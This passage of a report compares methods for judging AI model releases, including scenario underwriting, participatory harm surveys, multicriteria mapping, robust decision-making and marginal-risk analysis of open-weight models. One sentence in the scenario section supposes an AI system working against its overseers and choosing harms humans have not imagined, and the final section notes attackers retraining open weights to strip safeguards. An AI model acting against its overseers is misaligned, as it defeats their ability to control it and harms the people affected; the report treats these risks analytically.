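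Independence would also be hard to maintain over repeated rounds. Carpenter and colleagues want scenario writing and underwriting to inform and refine each other, but writers who see which scenarios receive high estimates may write more like them, whether or not those scenarios describe the largest risks.

### Prices without a loss record

Carpenter and colleagues present no trial of the method on AI. They say that small-scale versions exist in several fields, and that the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to run it. But a trial would take a long time to show whether the probabilities were right. If the chance of an event were 0.1 percent a year, ten years without one would be 99 percent likely, and if it were 1 percent a year, they would still be 90 percent likely. A decade without an event would therefore hardly reveal a tenfold error. Cyber insurers can correct their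 models using claims from real attacks, but underwriters have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

Detail makes a scenario's losses easier to estimate, but it also makes the scenario less likely. Suppose there is a 1 percent yearly chance of a radioactive car bomb somewhere in 100 equally likely cities. The chance of an attack in Atlanta on a particular day is then about 1 in 3.7 million, and lower still for a particular corner at 11 a.m. So underwriters would have to estimate the rate for a whole class of similar attacks and decide how wide that class is. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which details of a story are enough to estimate its frequency and severity. Detail can also make a story more vivid, and experiments have examined whether imagining a scenario makes people think it is more likely.

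The method is also one-sided, because writers look for catastrophes and nobody looks as hard for unimagined benefits. A developer that kept adding the losses from new scenarios could eventually decide to withhold almost any model. The developer could reduce this problem by also commissioning scenarios in which withholding a model leads to disaster, like the fourth state added to the maximin table.

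Carpenter and colleagues would publish each scenario with its estimates, but they concede that malicious people could learn from them. They add that an AI system working against its overseers might choose harms that humans have not yet imagined, which is a reason to keep some scenarios secret.

Scenario writers will always miss some harms, and a long list may make analysts overconfident that it is complete. The developer could roughly estimate how many harms are missing by asking two teams to make lists separately. If each team lists ten harms and eight appear on both lists, a method that ecologists use to count animals gives an estimated total of about 12 or 13 (10 × 10 / 8). If only two appear on both, the estimate is about 50. The method assumes that a team is as likely to think of one harm as another. But people with similar training tend to think of the same harms and miss the same ones,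 which would make the estimate too low. Carpenter and colleagues expect scenario writers to favour risks that their own community understands, and recommend using diverse teams and auditing how those teams choose their scenarios.

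## Participatory methods for naming and weighing harms

People outside an AI developer's field may think of harms that its staff and scenario writers would miss. Participatory methods let the developer ask these people to name a harm, describe what it would be like, or say how much it should count. A method that suits one of these tasks may not suit another. If a nurse points out that her hospital depends on software nobody had considered, it doesn't matter whether she is a typical nurse. But the developer can't learn from her answer alone how much nurses in general would mind losing that software.

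### Finding harms with a survey

Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, designed a survey that takes participants through four steps:

1. They read about two AI systems, one similar to current text and image generators and one that might exist in five to ten years, and list tasks that each could do. They then choose the task that AI would change most.
2. They describe the benefits of using AI for this task, and the harms if people misuse it or it works badly. They name the groups most affected and rate the size of each effect on an eight-point scale.
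3. They imagine that nobody ever develops AI for the task, then describe and rate the harms and benefits of going without it.
4. They say whether the application should be developed.

The researchers recruited 295 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and aimed for a balance of ages, ethnic groups and sexes. They sorted about a quarter of the written answers into themes by hand and used the language model GPT-4 to sort the rest. When they compared GPT-4's sorting with their own, the agreement was moderate or better.

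When participants considered misuse, 35 percent mentioned social or psychological harms, such as manipulation and damage to mental health, and 33 percent mentioned economic harms. Some expected people to lose trust in institutions, for example in doctors who relied on a faulty system. Mun and colleagues found that answers like these added to a list of harms that experts had drawn up, though the experts paid more attention to environmental harms and to the workers who prepare AI training data.

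The harm that participants rated as largest was one that few of them mentioned. Only about six said that misuse could set back progress on science or the environment, but they rated this harm 7.5 out of 8 on average, compared with 5.4 for economic harms. A developer that kept only the most common answers would have dropped it, although an average from so few people is not very reliable.

In the end, 83 percent of participants wanted their chosen application to be developed. The best predictor of this answer was how much harm they expected from not developing it, with a coefficient of 0.27, compared with 0.16 for the benefits of developing it. The two ratings for harms of development had no statistically significant effect. This suggests that researchers should ask survey participants what people would lose if a developer withheld a model, a loss that the invented example sets to zero. But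 each coefficient has a standard error of 0.07, so the gap between 0.27 and 0.16 could be due to chance.

The ratings may also partly reflect how people feel about AI in general. Of the participants who opposed their chosen application, 55 percent also thought the present-day kind of system should not exist, compared with 14 percent of the whole sample.

### Describing harms with short stories

Readers learn little from a label such as "political manipulation" about what the harm would be like for the people who suffer it. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) therefore used short stories to explain ten harms that generative AI could cause in the news media, including unemployment, addiction and misinformation. The stories were set in the United States five years in the future.

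In the first survey, 40 people each read three stories and suggested who should do what to prevent the harm. The researchers called each suggestion a "stakeholder-action pair" and merged similar ones, which left 228. In the second survey, 86 other people read the stories and rated how urgent the suggestions were and how much they agreed with them.

The first group gave responsibility to governments most often, in 27 percent of its suggestions, but only 10 percent of the suggestions that the second group considered most urgent did so. The second group favoured fact-checking, transparency and education, and consistently rated bans and strict limits on AI low. One suggestion, that technology companies should need users' consent to train personalisation algorithms on their data, came up only once in the first survey but was rated among the most urgent for its harm in the second. How often people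 suggest something is therefore a poor measure of how much they want it.

Averages also hid disagreement. Agreement with the suggestion that employers should not replace human jobs with AI averaged a mildly supportive 5.1 out of 7. The standard deviation was 2.2, much higher than the typical 1.5, so many people must have disagreed strongly with each other.

GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the participants reacted to its descriptions of harm instead of providing their own. The researchers preferred these stories because people tend to write more complicated ones that mix several harms. Using simpler stories made the answers easier to sort, but real harms often occur together. Someone who loses a job to AI may also become more isolated and easier to mislead. A developer that wants to know how people would experience a harm should let them write the story, or at least correct it.

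In a free-text answer in Particip-AI, one participant described how a system that kept misunderstanding its users could make them lose confidence and become reluctant to learn. An analyst who counted only the harm of the wrong answers themselves would miss these effects.

### Weighing harms with multicriteria mapping

Multicriteria mapping lets people compare options by their own standards. According to the STEPS Centre, which Andy Stirling co-directed, it began in 1997 in a project on genetically modified (GM) food that involved industry, government, academics and campaign groups. In *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (2001), Stirling and Mayer applied it to a GM crop because they thought regulators were neglecting many possible effects. People have since used it for decisions about energy, radioactive waste and public health, according to the University of Sussex's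 *Multicriteria Mapping*.

Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, describe a typical interview, which takes two to three hours:

1. The participant reviews a set of core options that the researchers have defined, and can add others.
2. The participant chooses the criteria for judging the options. The interviewer suggests examples only if the participant is stuck, and keeps them general, such as "public health" or "cost".
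3. The participant gives each option two scores on each criterion, one under pessimistic assumptions and one under optimistic assumptions. The interviewer notes what those assumptions are.
4. The participant gives each criterion a weight.
5. The participant looks at the resulting ranking and can go back to change any earlier answer.

The overall result for an option is a weighted sum:

R(a) = Σ_c w_c × S_c(a)

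Here w_c is the weight of criterion *c* and S_c(a) is the score of option *a* on that criterion. The calculation is done once with the pessimistic scores and once with the optimistic ones.

Suppose the AI developer interviews a security researcher and a hospital manager. Their answers are invented, and higher scores are better:

| Participant and criterion (weight) | A: open-weight release | B: staged access | C: withholding |
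|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher: repairing software flaws (70%) | 80–100 | 40–60 | 0 |
| Researcher: preventing misuse (30%) | 0–50 | 60–90 | 90–100 |
| **Researcher's overall result** | 56–85 | 46–69 | 27–30 |
| Manager: uninterrupted patient care (80%) | 0–70 | 70–90 | 80–100 |
| Manager: cheaper software (20%) | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| **Manager's overall result** | 20–76 | 68–84 | 64–80 |

Under both sets of assumptions, the researcher ranks open-weight release first and the manager ranks it last. If the developer averaged the midpoints of the two people's ranges, staged access would come first with 67, followed by open-weight release with 59 and withholding with 50. The averages would not show that the researcher and the manager disagreed about open-weight release.

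Coburn and colleagues want analysts to report such results side by side, with the participants' reasons. The reasons may show whether a disagreement is about facts or values. The manager's wide range for open-weight release depends on whether criminals could use the model to disrupt hospitals, which the developer can investigate. The researcher's 70 percent weight on repairing flaws is a value judgment that no investigation will settle. The results may also show an option both could accept, such as staged access, which neither ranks last.

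Some people will not trade a particular harm against any benefit. They can treat avoiding that harm as a principle instead of a criterion and rule out any option that violates it. If the manager refused to accept any release that could shut down an intensive care unit, no amount of cheap software would justify one.

The method may miss rare, extreme harms. If participants ask how pessimistic to be, the interviewer tells them to consider what seems "reasonably likely" to them. A power grid failure with a yearly chance of 0.1 percent might therefore not affect anyone's pessimistic score, just as a damage model that covered only the likely range would omit it. The developer could avoid this by asking participants to score rare disasters separately.

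### Replacing human raters with a language model

Interviews and surveys are too slow for testing thousands of policies. In their 2026 simulation, Barnett and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's o3-mini, instead of people, to rate the harm in each story before and after it was rewritten. They took the policies and the public's ratings of them from the 2025 surveys.

To test the model as a substitute for human raters, the researchers asked 109 people in the United States to rate 18 stories and compared their ratings with the model's. The correlations were 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. These figures are imprecise because there were only 18 stories. A standard calculation gives a 95 percent range of about 0.5 to 0.9 for severity and 0.2 to 0.8 for plausibility.

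This check also may not cover what the simulation needs, because the correlations are for ratings of individual stories and the simulation depends on how much a rating changes when policies are added. A model could be good at telling severe harms from mild ones but poor at judging how much a policy helps. The researchers compared o3-mini with two of Anthropic's Claude models and found no significant difference in these changes, but agreement between language models does not show that people would agree with them.

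The model also predicts an average, which removes the differences between people that multicriteria mapping is meant to preserve. The people it simulates hardly agreed with each other. In an earlier set of 234 stories, the average agreement between raters was only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups among the 109 people, so the disagreement may be mostly individual.

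A more basic problem is that the rewritten story determines whether a policy works. When harm reduction, cost and public support counted equally, the search chose only one or two policies, yet the severity rating fell by an average of 1.28 points on a five-point scale. When only harm reduction counted, it chose between 7 and 15 policies, and the rating fell by 1.76 points. One or two good policies might achieve most of the benefit, but a language model told to include a policy in a story may also tend to write a happier story, whatever the policy is. Human raters could not correct this, because they would be reading the same story.

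### A place on the list and a weight, but no probability

Participants who name an unmeasured harm can put it on the developer's list, which adds a state *s* to the expected-value formula. They can also give the harm a weight by saying how bad it would be, which helps to fill in v(a, s), but their participation does not supply the probability p(s).

Particip-AI asked people how large a harm would be but not how likely it was. The 2026 simulation included a plausibility rating, but used it only to discard stories that scored below 3 out of 5, and almost none did. Multicriteria mapping comes closest to asking about likelihood, because participants have to decide which assumptions are reasonably likely and can state a probability for their range.

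A developer that ranked harms by their ratings alone could therefore put a very unlikely harm ahead of a smaller but likely one.

The weight can still affect the decision, because it changes the breakeven probability, which was 2.8 percent in the two-state example. Suppose the people at risk convince the developer that the harm would be twice as bad as it assumed, at $2 billion for open-weight release and $200 million for staged access. The breakeven probability falls to 1.4 percent:

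25 / (2,000 − 200) = 1.4%

For this calculation, the developer needs to ask people to compare the harm with a loss of known size, because a rating of 6 out of 8 cannot be converted into dollars. It also needs evidence about whether the probability is above 1.4 percent, which experts or underwriters might provide.

### Objections and replies

These methods can be criticised for who takes part. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were mostly English speakers in the United States who were comfortable with technology, and the 2025 surveys did not use a representative sample either. Unrepresentative samples matter a great deal for weighing harms, since a different sample could give different weights, but less for finding them, because one person is enough to add a harm to the list. Multicriteria mapping includes a wide range of views, especially those of marginalised people,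 but a dozen interviews cannot show how many people hold each view.

The organisers of a participatory exercise can also influence the result. Mayer and Stirling (2004), in *GM crops*, argued that "those who choose the questions determine the answers", and called for the public to help choose the questions. In the 2025 surveys, the researchers chose the ten harms and left out suggestions that could not become policy, such as families talking about the news together. Multicriteria mapping gives participants more control, because they choose their own criteria and can add options. But the researchers still define the overall goal and the core options, and nobody can directly compare an option that only one participant has scored. Publishing the questions, the reasons and the data would at least let others see where the organisers influenced the result.

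Participants may also lack technical knowledge. Some participants in the 2025 surveys suggested that governments punish news organisations for spreading fake news, which the researchers thought would threaten press freedom. The usual response is to combine public input with expert analysis, as Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) recommend in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*. They argue that participation is most useful for revealing wider effects that decision makers neglect, and cite evidence from climate policy that it can lead to better decisions.

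But experts can be too quick to reject ideas. In the 2026 simulation, the four researchers acted as the experts, and any one of them could veto a policy as unworkable. They excluded 9 of the 31 policies against political manipulation. One was a proposal that social media companies should label AI-generated posts, which the researchers considered impossible because nobody can reliably identify all such posts. But a company could still label the posts it can identify. Experts should explain their vetoes and let participants revise the proposal.

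Readers may also mistake participants' views for forecasts. About 6 percent of the people in Particip-AI mentioned human extinction as a possible result of misuse. This does not mean that extinction has a 6 percent chance, or even that those people thought it was likely. Readers could make the same mistake with the 2026 simulation, which reduces each combination of policies to a single score. The mistake is harder to make with multicriteria mapping because it produces no single score.

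### From public views to a decision

None of these procedures says who should make the final decision or how. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, proposes a framework for policymakers that covers this step. It has three parts, which he calls spaces:

- In the coordinative space, the people involved agree on rules and procedures.
- In the communicative space, they debate what the AI system would mean for society.
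- In the decision space, policymakers decide whether to respond and with which policy, and are accountable for their choice.

Fourie thinks most AI regulation concentrates on risk, so he starts from the benefits. He asks how a system could expand what people can do and the opportunities they have. This could reveal unmeasured benefits that a list of harms would miss, such as cheap translation for people who can't afford an interpreter. But starting from benefits could also draw attention away from unmeasured harms, so the framework works best alongside a risk assessment, as Fourie intends.

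Accountability for the decision matters because a developer could run a public consultation and then ignore it. If the developer had to publish the harms people named and explain how it dealt with each one, outsiders could at least see which ones it had counted as zero.

None of the AI studies was part of a real decision to release a model. Particip-AI dealt with imagined uses, and only researchers, not policymakers, have tested the 2026 simulation. Mun and colleagues mention a 2023 Anthropic project that used public input to shape how a language model should behave, but not to decide whether to release it. It is unclear whether a participatory exercise has ever changed a developer's decision to release, limit or withhold a model. Outsiders would find it hard to tell because, as Whittlestone and Clarke point out, companies make many important decisions about AI without having to open them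 to public scrutiny.

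## Studies that compare scenario methods with conventional analysis

Advocates claim that scenario methods lead to better decisions when a harm has no reliable estimate. Researchers have tested this by applying different methods to the same problem and comparing the resulting choices, and by giving groups of people different information and comparing their decisions. Most of these tests use problems much simpler than the release of an AI model.

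### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared an expected-value optimum, a precautionary approach and three kinds of robust strategy on an invented problem in which a town profits from activities that pollute a nearby clear lake with phosphorus. The lake turns cloudy, perhaps permanently, if the phosphorus concentration rises above an unknown threshold.

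ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise that rebuilds part of the study, gives the details of the model. Next year's concentration is:

X_next = 0.2X + b + L (+ 0.25 if X has reached the threshold)

X is this year's concentration, b is the natural inflow, which averages 0.1, and L is the town's pollution. The extra 0.25 is phosphorus that a cloudy lake recycles. The town gains 1 for each unit of pollution and loses 10 for each year the lake is cloudy. If the town pollutes 0.31 units a year, one cloudy year cancels about 32 years of gains.

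In the exercise, evidence from nearby lakes suggests a threshold of about 0.8, but the true value could be from 0.3 to 0.9. With average inflow, the lake can absorb steady pollution of almost 0.62 a year if the threshold is 0.9, but less than 0.14 if it is 0.3. If the town fully trusts the evidence, the strategy with the highest expected value starts with pollution of 0.31 a year, raises that amount by up to 0.027 each year and keeps a safety margin below the estimated threshold. The town updates that estimate as it learns more.

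If the threshold is really 0.3, the concentration reaches about 0.44 after one year and the lake turns cloudy before the town has time to learn. Even if the town then stops polluting, natural inflow and recycled phosphorus keep the concentration at about 0.44, so the lake stays cloudy.

A more cautious strategy starts at 0.01, rises by at most 0.01 a year and keeps about twice the safety margin. The exercise reports these average values over 100 years, after discounting:

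| Strategy | If the threshold is 0.3 | If the threshold is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-value optimum | −311 | 15 |
| Cautious strategy | −17 | 7 |

The optimum is ahead by 8 if the threshold is high and behind by 293 if it is low. To balance these two possibilities, Lempert and Collins score each strategy by a weighted average of its regrets:

V = z × R_best + (1 − z) × R_worst

R_best is the expected regret if the town's best guess about the threshold is right, R_worst is the expected regret in the worst case, and z is the town's confidence in its best guess. A lower score is better. With the exercise's figures, the town should choose the optimum only if it is more than about 97 percent confident in that guess.

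These figures illustrate the study but are not its results. The exercise's author could not fully reproduce the original, partly because its list of parameters appears to contain misprints, and had to guess the cautious strategy's settings from a graph.

### When the robust strategy does better

Lempert and Collins tried three definitions of a robust strategy: giving up some optimal performance to depend less on assumptions, doing acceptably well in a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. They conclude that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and the town has enough options to choose from.

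The number of options matters, as an invented addition to the example shows. Suppose a third strategy has a regret of 3 if the threshold is high and 20 if it is low. This strategy scores best when the town's confidence is between 80 and about 99 percent. Without it, a town that is 90 percent confident would have to choose the very cautious strategy and give up more of the gains from development.

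An expected-value analyst could reach the same conclusions. With only two possible thresholds, the score ranks the strategies in the same order as their expected values would if the low threshold had a probability of 1 − z. An analyst who gave it a probability of 3 percent would therefore also choose the cautious strategy over the optimum. The exercise shows that trusting one narrow set of probabilities is dangerous, but not that expected-value analysis cannot recommend caution. The 97 percent figure is a breakeven point, which the town could calculate only because the model included the cost of a cloudy lake.

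Other studies of similar lakes have found the same danger. Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003), as summarised in *The Lake Problem*, showed that people who maximise expected utility can cause a lake to collapse periodically if they are uncertain about the threshold. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, found that the strategy with the highest expected utility did much worse under deep uncertainty.

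Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, used the lake to compare three versions of RDM. In the first, a computer searches for strategies that do well in a single reference future, then tests them in many others. The second repeats the search in several difficult futures. The third searches from the start for strategies that do well across a whole set of futures. The more the search took robustness into account, the better the strategies did across new futures, but the worse they did in individual reference futures. Letting the town adjust its pollution over time made the strategies more robust but did not reduce this tradeoff.

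McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, made a similar comparison between maximising expected utility and two rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. They used a version of Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy, and added the possibility that warming shuts down a major Atlantic Ocean current. They found that the more robust strategies involved more near-term spending on cutting emissions. They measured the worst case by the average of the worst outcomes, because the single worst outcome tends to get worse as analysts sample more futures.

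McInerney and colleagues decline to say which rule is best, and a simulation cannot settle that question because each rule is best by its own measure. No strategy can have a higher expected value than the expected-value optimum if the assumed probabilities are right, and none can have a better worst case than maximin. A simulation can show how much a town would give up under each rule when its assumptions are wrong.

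### The World Bank's projects

The lake studies compare scenario methods with a carefully calculated optimum, but real cost-benefit analyses are often much cruder. Bonzanigo and Kalra (2014), in *Making Informed Investment Decisions in an Uncertain World*, reviewed ten World Bank energy and transport projects approved between 2002 and 2011. They chose the ten at random from projects the bank classed as addressing climate change.

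The project documents usually evaluated in detail only the option that officials already preferred. Nine of the ten mentioned social and economic change as an uncertainty and eight mentioned population growth, but six omitted such outside conditions from the economic analysis. Nine tested whether the result would change if the investment cost more or less, while only one tested the discount rate. Analysts often varied an input by just 20 percent.

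Bonzanigo and Kalra write that the economic analysis included none of the risks in the documents' risk sections. This seems slightly too strong, because they also report that all ten projects listed delay as a key risk and two included it in the calculation. The other eight described the risk in words but left it out of the total, as US agencies do with unquantified benefits. A sample of ten is too small to show how common this is across the bank.

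Bonzanigo and Kalra then applied RDM to a 2006 World Bank project in Turkey that had compared eight ways to increase the electricity supply: seven types of power plant and imports from Bulgaria. Officials preferred to repair an existing coal plant because they thought it would produce electricity soonest. Bonzanigo and Kalra tested whether each option was the cheapest source of electricity and whether it earned a return of at least 12 percent, using 500 futures that varied seven uncertain factors.

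The demonstration shows that analysts can use RDM with the data and models from an ordinary economic analysis. It was not meant to show whether the 2006 decision was right, and it did not compare the forecasts with what happened later. Bonzanigo and Kalra left out a price on carbon because they kept the officials' original priorities, so the climate damage from burning coal counted as zero in all 500 futures.

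### RDM and adaptive pathways

An adaptive pathway is a plan in which planners move to the next action when the current one no longer meets their targets. In *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) applied adaptive pathways and robust decision-making (RDM) to a hypothetical stretch of river modelled on the Waal in the Netherlands.

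They found that the two methods complement each other. RDM identified the conditions under which a plan fails and clarified the trade-offs between plans, while the pathways approach showed how to change the plan over time. They also found that RDM analysts have to make many choices without direct guidance from the method, and that earlier choices affect later ones. Two competent teams could therefore recommend different plans for the same problem.

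Since both methods test plans in many futures, this comparison can't show whether either is better than cost-benefit analysis. Kwakkel and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Matrosov and colleagues that comes closer to testing this, because it compared RDM with an economic optimisation method from the UK water industry. The two methods gave quite different results, which suggested a need to combine them. The difference doesn't show which method gives the better plan.

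### Experiments with scenarios and forecasts

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) tested how people respond to scenarios, whereas in simulations a computer applies each decision rule perfectly. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under several conflicting aims and a lot of uncertainty. They all used software that encouraged them to explore a wide range of options, but one group's version was based on forecasts and the other's on scenarios.

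The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well across the full range of uncertainty. They apparently did so because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

The researchers had set out to find a somewhat different benefit. According to *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' description of the project, they expected scenarios to help people design new and better options. They planned to measure success by how often participants discovered a good adaptive strategy that was not on the initial list. Both groups explored in similar ways, which gives little support to the idea that scenarios help people find new options.

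The researchers also designed the task so that one strategy would satisfy the conflicting aims under a wide range of assumptions. In such a task, focusing on the worst futures leads people towards that strategy. If every robust strategy had been very expensive, the same focus might have led them to give up too much. Studying a scenario in which open-weight release loses $910 million would probably make the AI developer's staff more cautious too, but whether that improved their decision would depend on how likely the scenario was.

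Ram (2012), in *Extending the combined use of Scenarios and Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a doctoral thesis, tested a method in which decision makers score options on several criteria in a range of extreme scenarios. Ram replaced long stories with brief descriptions of the future at one point in time and chose between options by comparing regrets, converted into costs. The thesis tested the method in three ways:

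- in case studies of real decisions about infrastructure, farm products and the sale of a port;
- in a simulation that measured how much worse each decision rule did than an ideal procedure;
- in a controlled experiment on how much detail scenarios need.

In the experiment, Ram recorded how many minutes people took to evaluate the options' consequences. Ram also asked them whether they had enough information, whether the scenarios covered enough possibilities, whether the process improved the options and how satisfied they were. These answers measure how people experienced the method, and people can be satisfied with a process that leads them to a bad decision. Ram concludes that combining scenarios with scoring mainly seems to make it more efficient to collect people's judgments and to make the options more robust. How well it works depends on how much accuracy decision makers need and how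 they feel about risk.

Experts may also respond differently from the students in earlier experiments on scenario planning. *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) reports three field experiments with practitioners. Using several scenarios changed the experts' judgments about investments but, contrary to earlier findings, did not change their confidence overall. A scenario workshop could therefore change which option the AI developer's staff prefer without making them less confident.

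### When imagined futures add up to more than one

Scenarios can also distort estimates of probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who worked through detailed scenarios of a country's future tended to rate many of them as more likely than before. The probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes could then add up to more than 100 percent. The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters. They were good at finding reasons why each scenario might come true, but did not lower the probabilities of the others to compensate.

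This doesn't conflict with the finding about confidence, because Phadnis and colleagues measured how sure people were of their judgments about investments, while Tetlock measured how likely people thought certain events were.

Analysts can correct part of the problem by asking for the probability of every possible outcome and dividing each one by the total. If the AI developer's experts put severe harm at 4 percent but their probabilities add up to 150 percent, the corrected figure is about 2.7 percent. That is just below the breakeven point of 2.8 percent, so open-weight release becomes the better choice. However, the correction assumes that the experts exaggerated every probability by the same proportion. If the workshop had concentrated on severe harm, that probability would likely need a larger cut.

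RDM may be open to the same distortion, because people estimate the probability of the conditions in which an option fails only after thinking about them at length. This risk would be lower if a separate group that had not taken part in the scenario work estimated the probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar separation between scenario writers and underwriters for AI catastrophes.

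### Simulated problems and real outcomes

In the lake and river studies, the researchers know the model that generates the outcomes. They can draw a threshold at random and see which strategy works, but a harm that nobody put in the model can't appear. These studies therefore test how methods handle unknown probabilities, but not harms that nobody has described.

Many of the tests also come from people who helped create the methods. Lempert, one of RDM's developers, is an author of the lake study, the climate study and the fishery experiment. He also worked on *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015), which used experiments and interviews to evaluate the scenarios that RDM analysts find by computer. Haasnoot and Walker helped develop adaptive pathways, and Ram tested her own method. Developers know how to apply their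 methods properly, but they also choose the test problems, and they are unlikely to choose problems on which they expect their methods to do badly.

Evidence from real decisions is mostly anecdotal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that the delivery company UPS decided to invest in retail locations because of a scenario about a deregulated global market. Nobody knows what UPS would have done without the scenario. The article adds that the few experiments on scenario planning reached conflicting conclusions.

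Following more decisions to their outcomes would help only if researchers followed many of them. Suppose ten developers face the two-state version of the invented example, each with an independent 5 percent chance of severe harm. Staged access is the better choice for all of them, with an expected value of $60 million compared with $40 million for open-weight release. But there is a 60 percent chance that none of the ten harms occurs, and then every developer that chose open-weight release would be $25 million better off than with staged access. A researcher who judged the methods by these results would wrongly conclude that staged access wasted money.

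None of the studies described here tested the methods on a decision about AI, so their results may not apply to one. A developer could run a test like the fishery experiment by giving two groups of staff the same evidence about a proposed release, one as forecasts and the other as scenarios. This would show whether scenarios change the decision, but finding out whether they improve it would take much longer.

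### Time, skill and data

Breakeven analysis takes the least work of these methods because analysts can reuse the figures from a cost-benefit analysis. For the cost-benefit analysis, they need a value for every effect they count, and finding one can take years of research.

Writing narrative scenarios doesn't require a computer model, but it takes participants a lot of time. A two-day workshop for ten managers uses 20 working days, not counting preparation. For multicriteria mapping, a dozen interviews of two to three hours each take 24 to 36 hours, not including analysis.

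RDM analysts need a model, and a range for each uncertain factor. The computing time depends mostly on the model. Testing eight options in 500 futures, as in the Turkish case, takes 4,000 calculations, compared with eight for a single best estimate. A computer can finish in just over an hour if each calculation takes a second, but needs about five and a half months if each takes an hour.

Searching for new options takes more computing. Testing 10,000 possible plans in 100 futures would require a million calculations, which would take about 12 days at one second each. Kwakkel and colleagues note that the search they used to design adaptive pathways requires more computing than RDM because it covers the possible plans more thoroughly. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think that repeating the search in several difficult futures is a practical compromise.

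Skilled analysts may be harder to find than computing time. Bonzanigo and Kalra believe that ordinary project teams could adopt RDM with few extra resources, but Kwakkel and colleagues describe many choices that analysts must make without guidance, which suggests that beginners would struggle. In *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) found 28 guides and similar resources, as well as 16 software tools, for RDM and related methods. Most of the guidance introduces the ideas, and much less explains how to carry out a particular method. Many examples concern water, and the software still has trouble with large problems. Schlumberger and colleagues report that few decision makers use these methods, partly because the resources are scattered.

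A study is worth its cost only if it is likely enough to change the decision. Suppose severe harm has a 5 percent probability and the AI developer would publish its model if no study were done. Switching to staged access would raise the expected value by $20 million, so a $1 million study is worthwhile if it has more than a 5 percent chance of causing the switch. If a short breakeven calculation would have led the developer to switch anyway, the larger study adds nothing to this decision.

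## Decisions to release or restrict AI models

The tests of these methods did not involve AI releases, but AI developers have publicly explained some of their decisions to release or restrict models. Most of these explanations describe what a model can do in capability tests, which do not measure how many people would misuse the model, how much damage they would do, or what everyone else would lose if the developer held it back. The developer still has to handle these unknowns in some way, even if only by leaving them out.

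### Marginal risk and how it adds up

People usually judge an open-weight release by its marginal risk, the risk that it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If R_k is the total risk after the *k*th release, then:

marginal risk of release k = R_k − R_(k−1)

If criminals can already get certain instructions from a search engine or an older model, withholding a new model that gives the same instructions would prevent almost no harm. For a single decision, it is right to compare the new model with what is already available, because an expected-value analyst also compares the world with the release to the world without it.

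The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used this standard in its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence to conclude either that the government should restrict open-weight models or that restrictions would never be appropriate. It therefore recommended that the government impose no restrictions for now, collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and act if the evaluation showed a need. NTIA did not claim that uncertain future risks were zero, but under its plan they had no effect on what developers could publish in the meantime. The California water agency also planned to monitor and respond, but it could make up for a shortage after noticing one, whereas a government that discovers a dangerous open-weight model after its release can restrict only later models.

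Small marginal risks can add up to a large total. Suppose a regulator accepts any release that adds less than 1 unit of risk, and ten developers publish models that add 0.5 units each. Every release passes, but together they add 5 units. Each developer measures from a baseline that already includes the earlier releases, so nobody compares the final total with the risk before the first release.

The benefits of releases add up as well as the risks, so the total risk alone does not show that the releases were a mistake. In the two-state example, suppose each open-weight release has a 0.5 percent chance of causing severe harm. Each release then adds $4.5 million of expected harm and $25 million of measured benefit compared with staged access, so ten releases add $45 million of harm and $250 million of benefit. Accumulation changes the answer if there is a total risk that society will not accept,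 or if each unit of risk does more damage than the last. If damage is the square of the total risk in percentage points, the first release adds 0.25 to the damage and the tenth adds 4.75, 19 times as much. A developer that checked only whether its model was slightly more capable than the previous one would not notice this increase.

Marginal risk can be zero for every developer while total risk rises. If two developers publish equally capable models on the same day, each can point out that its release adds no risk, since the other model is available anyway. A regulator could detect the increase by also measuring how total risk has changed since a fixed date.

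The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk with the release minus the risk without it, and for an unmeasured harm both are unknown. Developers usually compare the model's capabilities with those of existing models instead, since capabilities are easier to test. That comparison helps only if the harm depends mainly on capability, rather than on how many people have access or how well potential targets are defended.

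### The evidence on open weights

The most detailed recent proposal for judging open-weight releases is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It starts from the fact that an open-weight release is irreversible. Afterwards, the developer can't see who is using the model or trace misuse back to its source. Attackers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered copy. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident, since experiments have found that retraining on harmless data sometimes does this. If the developer later fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only the people who choose to install it.

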